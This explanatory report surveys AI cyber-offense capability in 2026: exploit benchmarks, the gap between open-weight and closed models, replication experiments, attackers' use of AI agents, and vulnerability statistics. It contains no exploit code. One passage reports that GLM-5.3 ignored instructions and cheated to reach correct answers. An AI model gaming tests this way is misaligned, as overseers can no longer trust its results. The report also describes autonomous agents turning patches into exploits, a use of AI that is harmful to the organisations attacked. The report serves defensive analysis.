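The models of autumn 2026 are stronger still. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models in July, had built working exploits for 166 in the same harness.

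These are OpenAI's own results, but Irregular, an outside evaluator, has seen something similar. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a previously unknown memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that ran code on the server. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity. One way to reach that level, by OpenAI's definition, is to find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected, important systems without human help.

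### Benchmark scores and the length of tasks

The CyberGym benchmark no longer distinguishes well between the best models. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used it to test models on 188 open-source codebases, and the models found 17 new bugs, according to NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* reported that by June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on the benchmark's main task, reproducing known flaws. The general GPT-5.5 was close behind at 81.8%.

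ExploitGym is the follow-on to CyberGym, and models still have room to improve on it. In November, OpenAI reported scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. But in June it had reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is older than both. The test conditions probably changed between the two announcements. Scores depend on the harness, the time limit and the protections, so only those obtained under the same conditions are safe to compare. Neither benchmark measures discovery well, because the model reproduces an already known flaw in CyberGym and is given a description of the flaw to exploit in ExploitGym.

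The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. The institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of expert work.

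In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. In May the institute said it was too early to tell whether this was a one-time jump or a new, faster trend.

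The estimate depends on few models, but leaving out any one of those before Mythos only moves the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering tasks in general, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. The institute's figures understate what models can do, because it limited the models to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task and a simple harness. But success in a small test system doesn't show how well a model would do against a real network with people defending it.

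A more basic problem is that the tests have become too easy. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, so the institute can't say how long a task must be before the model starts to fail.

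## How far can freely downloadable models do the same?

The best open-weight models can now find previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. In July 2026 they were still much worse at turning a vulnerability into a working exploit than the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. By the end of September, an open-weight model had nearly matched what the strongest closed model could do in April.

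This gap matters because it is the time defenders have to use the best closed models before anyone can download something similar. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once other people have copies of its parameters.

### A lag of four to seven months

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. For each open-weight model, it looked for a closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between their release dates. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

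The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

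AISI puts more trust in the short tasks because it has many more of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls partway through a network lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The two kinds of test can give quite different results. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even then.

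The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore give a cheap model many more attempts.

However, a lag in months doesn't show how much better the leading models are. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, which came before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An open-weight model could be only a few months behind and still fail at tasks the leading models did routinely.

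### Kimi K3 and the 41 exploit tasks

This happened with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on July 16. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly. One of the tests was ExploitBench, the set of 41 patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 built no exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice. The leading US models built one for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

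Kimi K3 got part of the way, scoring 32% when given credit for earlier steps, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could get less from those models than their scores suggest.

In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's one success shows it can take over a small, poorly defended network if someone gives it a way in.

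Neither test measures how well a model can find unknown flaws in a large program. Tests of hacking ability differ mainly in how much they give the model at the start:

| Test | What the model starts with | What it has to do | What this mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | A small, self-contained system | Find and exploit a weakness, or solve a related problem | Discovery and exploitation on a small scale |
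| CyberGym | A codebase and a description of a known flaw | Trigger the flaw | Reproduction |
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable program and its fix | Build an exploit | Exploitation |
| The Last Ones | Access to a weakly defended network | Complete a long attack | Planning and persistence |
| FrontierCyber | Real software | Find a flaw and prove that it does harm | Discovery and exploitation |

FrontierCyber belongs to Irregular, the outside evaluator that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made progress on the FrontierCyber tasks but completed none. Kimi K3 did better on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, becoming the first open-weight model to solve one. At the end of 2025, no model publicly tested on those scenarios, open or closed, had solved any.

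### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Zhipu launched its next model, GLM-5.3, in mid-August. It can build complete exploits without human help, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the model's results were close to those of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos in early April, so an open-weight model approached its skill at exploitation after a little over four months. That lag was about the same as AISI had estimated, although AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

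Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and had restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability. Anthropic therefore has a reason to stress the danger of an open-weight rival, but other testers also found a large improvement. In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write exploit code had more than doubled since the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result yet for an open-weight model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

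In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model reached some correct answers by cheating. Testers therefore need to check how a model got an answer before counting it as evidence of skill.

Most of this evidence is about exploitation. On discovery, Zhipu says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports these figures, along with Zhipu's claim that the model beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym. The value of Zhipu's count depends on who confirmed the findings. The CyberGym claim is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions, because one model's score on that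 benchmark can vary fivefold with the amount of information it gets about each flaw, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the IT company noze.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the parameters by November 4. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%. So the removal cost the new model 9.5 points, but it still gained 48 points overall. (These are Moonshot's own figures, so it isn't safe to compare the 81% with the official ExploitBench scores.)

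A likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on general skill with code. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The essay *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* notes that Anthropic has offered the same explanation for Mythos, saying that it didn't train the model specifically to find or exploit vulnerabilities and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If this is right, leaving obviously dangerous material out of the training data won't remove most of the ability, and a developer couldn't remove that much without making the model worse at programming.

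### What small models did with one function

In April, three months before the official tests of Kimi K3, a widely quoted experiment had seemed to show that much weaker models could already match Mythos. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, took two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. It gave the relevant code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight identified the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

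But the models did not have to search for the flaw. AISLE gave each one the flawed function and told it that the function handled credentials from the network and that a certain length came from the incoming message. This is like showing someone the few lines of the clinic's booking server that answer test messages and telling them that a stranger chooses the number.

The FreeBSD flaw is also a textbook case, in which the program copies more data than it has room for. The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler, because three separate conditions have to combine. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* notes that AISLE's question pointed the models to the kind of arithmetic involved. Even so, only one of the eight models fully explained the flaw, and another came close. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

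After AISLE published these results, a reader found that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE then gave the repaired version to six models, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still called the code vulnerable, and only one model was right every time. If a model calls both versions vulnerable, its correct answer on the flawed code is weak evidence that it recognized the flaw.

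False alarms are a minor nuisance when the model reads one function, but they add up quickly in a large program. OpenSSL has 15,232 functions by OpenAnt's count. A model that wrongly flagged only 2% of them would produce about 300 false reports, and somebody would have to find the real flaws among them. (The true rate would probably be far below the 12 in 18 that AISLE saw, since a repaired function looks very much like the flawed one.)

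Fort agrees that the experiment did not test whether models could find vulnerabilities in a whole codebase. AISLE argues that a good harness can narrow the codebase down to the relevant code, and that a cheap model is then often good enough. AISLE sells such a harness, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be right.

### One function or a whole file

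Later in April, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested models on the same two flaws but gave them less help. It used three leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that it counted as open (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). Each model had eight attempts to find each flaw when given the whole file, and eight more when given only the flawed function.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) shows how much the results changed when models were given only the relevant function instead of the whole file. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 put the right flaw first in only 2 of their 32 attempts with the whole file, but identified at least part of the flaw in all 32 with the function alone. Qwen 3.6-plus went from 1 success in 16 attempts to nearly all of them. The others were less consistent. Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw in every attempt, even when given only the function,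 and DeepSeek R1 once described the flaw correctly and then concluded that the code was safe.

In this test, the amount of code the model was given mattered more than whether the model was open or closed, partly because a whole file contains many other things that look suspicious. In 18 of the 80 whole-file attempts, the model mentioned the right function but presented a different bug as its main finding.

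Semgrep's test was still much easier than searching a whole program, because Semgrep had already chosen the file and told the models that there was a vulnerability to find. A model searching an operating system has to go through thousands of files, most of which contain nothing serious. On the other hand, the test allowed only eight attempts, and Semgrep points out that a model that needs ten may still be a good choice if it costs a tenth as much.

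Semgrep also found support for AISLE's main argument. Models consistently did better when ordinary program analysis first picked out promising parts of the code than when they had to read whole files. AISLE later built a harness of this kind and rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, but did not report finding the OpenBSD one. Vidoc Security says that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which had done so badly with whole files, reproduced Mythos findings in a structured workflow.

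The harness seems to help less with exploitation. Cloudflare ran other frontier models in the harness it had used for Mythos, and they found a fair number of the same bugs. However, they typically described a bug well and then stopped, without combining it with others into a working attack. Anthropic reports a similar gap in its Firefox test, where Opus 4.6 built only two exploits and Mythos succeeded 181 times. The official tests and the replications seem to disagree mainly because they tested different parts of the work. Kimi K3 failed at building complete exploits, which is the last and hardest part, while AISLE's models succeeded at recognising a flaw after someone else had done the searching.

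### Open-weight models in a full search

A few teams have gone further and let open-weight models search for new flaws. In an August 2026 article for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, the security researcher Niels Provos describes a free harness called IronCurtain. One copy of the model directs the search without reading the code. It reads a journal of what the other copies have tried and decides what to investigate next. Each of the other copies starts fresh from the journal and files on disk, so no session has to hold the whole investigation. The harness then tests suspected flaws by running code.

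Provos first used the harness with Claude models, then switched to GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, without changing anything else. GLM-5.1 found an eighteen-year-old memory flaw in a widely used library and wrote a test that confirmed it. Provos used Claude Opus 4.7 to analyze the flaw's severity in more depth, which it was better at.

A weaker model can cost more to use than its price per token suggests. GLM-5.1 used 27 million tokens per run on average, against about 10 million for the Claude models, because it needed more rounds to reach a conclusion. A search with it cost about as much as one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($30), though much less than one with Opus 4.6 ($150).

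Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw. But the reproduction used Claude models and some manual steering, so it is not evidence about open-weight models.

Other discoveries are reported in less detail. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Winfunc, a security firm, used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six vulnerabilities in NGINX, a very common web server. According to Aspen Digital, a researcher has found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, the model that built no complete exploit on ExploitBench. These cases show that open-weight models can find real flaws, but not how often they do, because people rarely report searches that found nothing.

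Testing models on software with known flaws gives a better estimate of the share they find. Hacktron, which sells automated security testing, used its own harness to run eight models on an open-source web application with 15 known vulnerabilities. The maintainers had published the fixes too late to appear in the models' training data. Two downloadable models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, found 8 and 7 of the flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, found 6, though the best closed models did better than all three. This is limited evidence because the test covered only one small application, and a difference of one or two flaws could easily be luck.

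Semgrep got a similar result in June with a benchmark for one common flaw, in which a website returns a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. The score combines precision and coverage. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that, with only a prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 32%. Semgrep's own product scored between 53% and 61%. Open-weight models may therefore be close to many closed models at finding ordinary flaws in web applications, even when they are months behind the leading models on browsers and operating systems.

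### Models that run on a laptop

Most people can't run the best open-weight models on their own computers. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, more than forty times what a 32-gigabyte laptop has. Provos ran GLM-5.1 on Zhipu's servers, and a smaller Qwen model that might have run locally could not manage the workflow.

SRLabs, a security firm, had better luck with a small Qwen model on a simpler job. It wanted to know whether clients such as banks, which may not want to send their code to an outside service, could have a model review it locally. Nohl, in *Beyond Fable*, reports how many possible vulnerabilities each of four models listed in two web applications:

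| Model | Where it ran | Financial application | Voting application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Laptop | 49 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | Cloud service | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cloud service | 43 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Laptop | 17 | Not tested |

The numbers in the table are raw counts that include false positives, so they don't show that the small Qwen model was as good as Opus 4.6. A model can raise its count by reporting more doubtful problems. Nohl says security experts and developers looked at the quality of the findings, but the raw counts don't reflect that review. Qwen also rated at least one flaw as more serious than the public catalogue of vulnerabilities does.

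The small models also had more help, because a large cloud model had divided their work into six narrow tasks, each with exact files to read and commands to run. This kind of preparation benefits strong models too. On the financial application, splitting one long instruction into steps raised Opus 4.6's findings from 22 to 43, but Gemma's only from 12 to 17.

The models often found different problems. Together, the four models reported 53 categories of vulnerability, but only two categories appeared in all four models' reports. Gemma, the weakest by count, found disabled permission checks that Opus 4.6 had missed. A small local model can therefore be useful as a second check, even for a team that already has a better model.

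In SRLabs' setup, the source code never left the laptop, but the cloud model received file names, the database structure and the final list of findings.

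## Are attackers already using language models to find vulnerabilities?

Yes, though most of the public evidence concerns flaws that someone else had already found. By November 2026, Google had described one zero-day exploit that criminals probably developed with a model, and one system whose AI agents turned published fixes into attacks. Nobody has shown that attackers are getting many zero-days from models, but attacks that use them would be hard to notice.

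### A zero-day in criminal hands

The zero-day case comes from the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for Google. Google sells both AI models and security services. The group learned that several prominent criminals planned to use a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser to attack many organisations at once.

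The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone. The criminals would still have needed a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error. The developer had built in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the rule that everyone needs a second proof. Fuzzers usually miss such errors.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. It infers this from the exploit, a script with tutorial-style comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it by reading the code and then asked a model for the script. Google adds that models are good at noticing this kind of contradiction, while older tools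 are not. That makes it more likely that a model found the flaw, but people can notice such contradictions too.

Google reported the flaw to the tool's developer and says discovering the plan "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the developer has issued a fix, and that errors in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered the plan.

Google can also see some of the requests that hackers send to models. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. Another group asked Gemini, Google's model, to look for flaws in the built-in software of routers. These requests are direct evidence of what the groups wanted but don't show whether the answers were useful.

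### Agents that worked from published fixes

By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly used teams of AI agents instead of just asking a model questions. Its main example was a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agents examined fixes for popular web applications, looked for the flaw behind each one, and wrote and launched exploits. Two months earlier, Google had not seen any attacker use a fully autonomous system like this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026).

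It is less clear how well the system worked. The server held data stolen from victims, so the operator had probably broken into some systems. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the stolen data doesn't prove that the agents' exploits succeeded. A comment in the configuration file described the system as a "pilot". The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The comments were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a government.

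*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage. But in the sentence Otto quotes, Google claims only that the attackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", so a person may still have chosen the targets or sorted the stolen data. "Discovery" here meant working out what a published fix had repaired, which is usually easier than finding a zero-day.

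Other attackers are using free AI tools made for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one such tool, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. These tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities. Google says that for now they favour speed over stealth, leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

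AI's role in one large campaign is inferred. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers as zero-days. Another campaign began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. SiliconANGLE reports that its attackers probably used language models to build their exploits. This is plausible, because security researchers had done the same within a day.

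### Twice as many recorded vulnerabilities

The number of exploited vulnerabilities is rising, as we would expect if models were helping attackers a great deal. But it is rising more slowly than the number of vulnerabilities researchers are finding.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by November 13. A separate count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new vulnerabilities with AI's help. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442, so most of the increase comes from the many other people and companies now searching code with AI.

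Over the same period, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. The total doubled, so the number exploited would have doubled too. At 1.4% of CVE.ICU's totals, attackers would have exploited about 670 vulnerabilities in 2025 and about 1,370 so far in 2026, which would leave defenders with about 700 more to deal with.

Narrower counts show a smaller rise. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks. It added 324 in 2026 by November 27, up from 224 by the same date in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Google's study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* by Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee, was published on September 30 and covers January to August. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the study's monthly averages.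 The table converts the other counts to monthly averages too, because the 2026 figures don't cover a full year.

| Monthly average | 2025 | 2026 so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities (CVE.ICU) | 4,010 | 9,370 | 2.3 |
| Additions to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities (to November 27 in both years) | 21 | 30 | 1.4 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google tracked | 10.5 | 18 | 1.7 |
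| Exploited zero-days that Google tracked | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |

VulnCheck's share implies many more exploited vulnerabilities than CISA or Google lists, probably because the organisations use different sources and standards of proof. All the counts rose, but neither CISA's nor Google's doubled. Microsoft's monthly updates are an extreme example of the gap between the number of vulnerabilities found and the number exploited. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced 1,415 vulnerabilities in October 2026, compared with about 100 a month before June, and that attackers had exploited one of them.

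Attackers seem no more likely to exploit vulnerabilities found by AI than others. In July, VulnCheck put the share of AI-discovered vulnerabilities that had been exploited at about 1% (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). This share could rise, since attackers have had little time to use recently disclosed vulnerabilities. It also counts vulnerabilities rather than victims, and a single vulnerability can expose hundreds of organisations.

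### Is there a flood of new zero-days?

The best baseline for zero-days is Google's annual count. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. At 11 a month, the total for 2026 would be about 132. The August count was 22, a rate that would produce 264 in a year, but one unusual month could be chance.

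Most of the growth in Google's data comes from vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Of the 7.5 additional exploited vulnerabilities a month, about three are zero-days and the rest are N-days, whose number more than doubled. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the study as attributing the rise to fast, targeted attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have a model study a fix than to search for something new. This fits what the agents on the exposed server were doing, but the totals alone can't show how attackers wrote their exploits.

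Attackers can also benefit from AI without using it, by exploiting flaws that others found with AI and published. An AI agent from the security-testing company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the flaw being published, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more were doing so. Some of the flaws AI finds are very useful to attackers. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI found would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network, compared with 26% of the rest. Google says this is largely because researchers point their agents at critical systems.

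### Can inexperienced attackers do it?

Skilled attackers found vulnerabilities long before language models existed, so it would be a bigger change if models let people with little skill find them too. Forescout, which sells security products, tested this by giving eight models a command line, some analysis tools and simple instructions of the kind an inexperienced attacker might write.

All eight models found the flaws in two short practice programs. Four then built a working exploit for an easy exercise, and two of these, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also built one for a harder exercise. A year earlier, 93% of the 50 models in Forescout's first test had failed to build an exploit, and the few that succeeded had needed a lot of help from the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit exercises.

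The models did much worse on real software. Forescout gave them an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks, after removing some of the easier flaws. It asked only for critical flaws that would let a remote attacker run code, and gave each model five attempts.

| Result | Attempts out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Found a real flaw of this kind | 5 |
| Reported something false or not exploitable in this way | 28 |
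| Concluded that there was no such flaw | 7 |

Opus 4.6 had three of the five successes. One was a previously unknown flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed when they examined the program by hand. Kimi K2.5, which had solved all the exercises, was wrong all five times.

Forescout concludes that the best models make finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "accessible to inexperienced attackers". The exercises support this better than the OpenNDS test does. In that test, Forescout's experts separated five good answers from 28 bad ones, and a beginner would have to do the same. No beginners took part, so the test can't show where they would get stuck or whether they would keep going.

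But the test probably understates what beginners can do now. By autumn 2026, much stronger models were available, and a harness can test candidates automatically. Forescout used one to cut 72 warnings about a newer version of OpenNDS to six, and a second agent cut those to two, both real. Setting this up took some expertise, but people can share a working harness as easily as any other program.

Criminals are interested in using language models. Forescout found that experienced members of criminal forums, who had been sceptical of AI a year earlier, were now teaching newcomers to use it. They had mostly lost interest in "underground" models and preferred commercial or open-weight ones. However, the lessons also covered phishing and spreading malware, so their interest in AI is only partly about finding vulnerabilities.

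### Why attackers' use of models is hard to see

An exploit doesn't reveal how its author found the vulnerability. In Google's May case, the criminals left a model's comments in the script but could have deleted them. A model's developer can look for suspicious requests only on its own service. The exposed server was also connected to local models, which no developer can monitor.

Zero-day attacks can also stay secret for a long time. Charrier and colleagues count only detected and disclosed attacks, and they think the count is especially incomplete for routers and security appliances, which usually can't run the software that detects intrusions. In the large study mentioned earlier, attacks went undisclosed for 312 days on average. If that still holds, an attack that began when GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026 would typically become public around June 2027. The low number of known cases is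 therefore weak evidence that few attacks have happened.

The known cases are probably not typical. One attacker left a server open to the internet, and many of the AI tools that Google has seen leave obvious traces. A careful espionage group would be much harder to catch. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, found that malware mostly used AI for separate jobs, such as development and delivery, rather than for fully autonomous attacks, but this covers only the malware that investigators have been able to examine.

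The number of public exploits makes attackers look more capable than they are, and a rise in that number is poor evidence that attacks are increasing. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two vulnerabilities on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) says that fakes written by AI are now common whenever a vulnerability gets a lot of attention. VulnCheck's researchers, who check public exploits by hand, most often reject an entry because it contains no exploit code.

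### Why stolen passwords and old flaws may still be cheaper

Attackers don't need a new vulnerability if there is an easier way in. Google says that even intrusions carried out with AI agents rely on the usual stolen passwords and unpatched machines, although agents can work faster and attack more targets.

Suppose a criminal wants patient records from the clinic with the booking server. A receptionist there may have used the same password on another website that has since leaked it. Trying that password takes almost no effort, and if it works, the break-in looks like an ordinary login. A zero-day takes work to find and turn into an exploit, and it becomes much less useful once someone notices the attack and the developer publishes a fix. Even the criminals in Google's May case needed passwords before they could use their zero-day.

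For a similar reason, old vulnerabilities take little effort to exploit. Their descriptions are public, often with a working exploit, and many machines go unpatched for years. According to Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026), 46% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

The 2025 figures also suggest that zero-days were too expensive for most criminals. Google linked only nine of that year's 90 zero-days to financially motivated groups. Spyware companies, their customers and state espionage groups used more, perhaps because they often need to reach a particular person or organisation and can't switch to an easier victim. If models make zero-days much cheaper, the number that criminals use should rise well above nine.

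## Why might the same tool help attackers more than defenders?

An attacker and a defender who get the same list of flaws from the same model may benefit unequally, because they need different things from that list. The argument that attackers gain more has four premises: an attacker needs only one flaw, can ignore false positives, can start at once, and can choose the weakest target. Each is partly true. Together they support the argument strongly for software that nobody is checking, but much less for software whose developers search it thoroughly.

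### An attacker needs only one flaw

The usual version of this premise, as in CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), is that defenders have to secure a vast number of possible weak points while "attackers need only succeed once". (CNAS is an American think tank that studies national security.)

Suppose, for example, that a program has 20 flaws, and its developers find and fix each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average they fix 18, but the chance that they fix all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

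Suppose that attackers find each remaining flaw with probability 0.5. For any one flaw, the chance that the developers miss it and the attackers find it is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The chance that this happens with at least one of the 20 is about 64%. The attackers are much worse at searching than the developers, yet they will probably find a flaw they can try to exploit. If the program had 200 flaws, they almost certainly would.

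By the same arithmetic, fixing the last few flaws is worthwhile. If the developers fixed each flaw with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the attackers' chance of success would fall from 64% to about 10%.

One counterargument is that finding a single flaw may not be enough to break in. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that any one path into a system is enough, but every step on that path has to work. To take over Firefox, for example, an attacker needs a flaw in the JavaScript engine and another that lets them escape the sandbox.

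Lohn (2026) of CSET calculates how much such layers reduce risk in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. If an attack has to get past *n* independent defences, and each fails with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a one in a thousand chance of causing a breach. To keep the risk that low, the defender needs about three more defences of the same quality against ten times as many attacks, or about 16 more than the original ten against a million times as many. Lohn concludes that a few extra layers can make up for an enormous increase in the number of attacks.

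This works only if the defences are independent. A single flaw in an operating system might disable several of them at once. Some software also has few layers of defence, and Lohn gives Heartbleed as an example. In the clinic's booking server, a stranger's message goes straight to the faulty function, so one flaw is enough to steal passwords.

### Who has to check the false positives?

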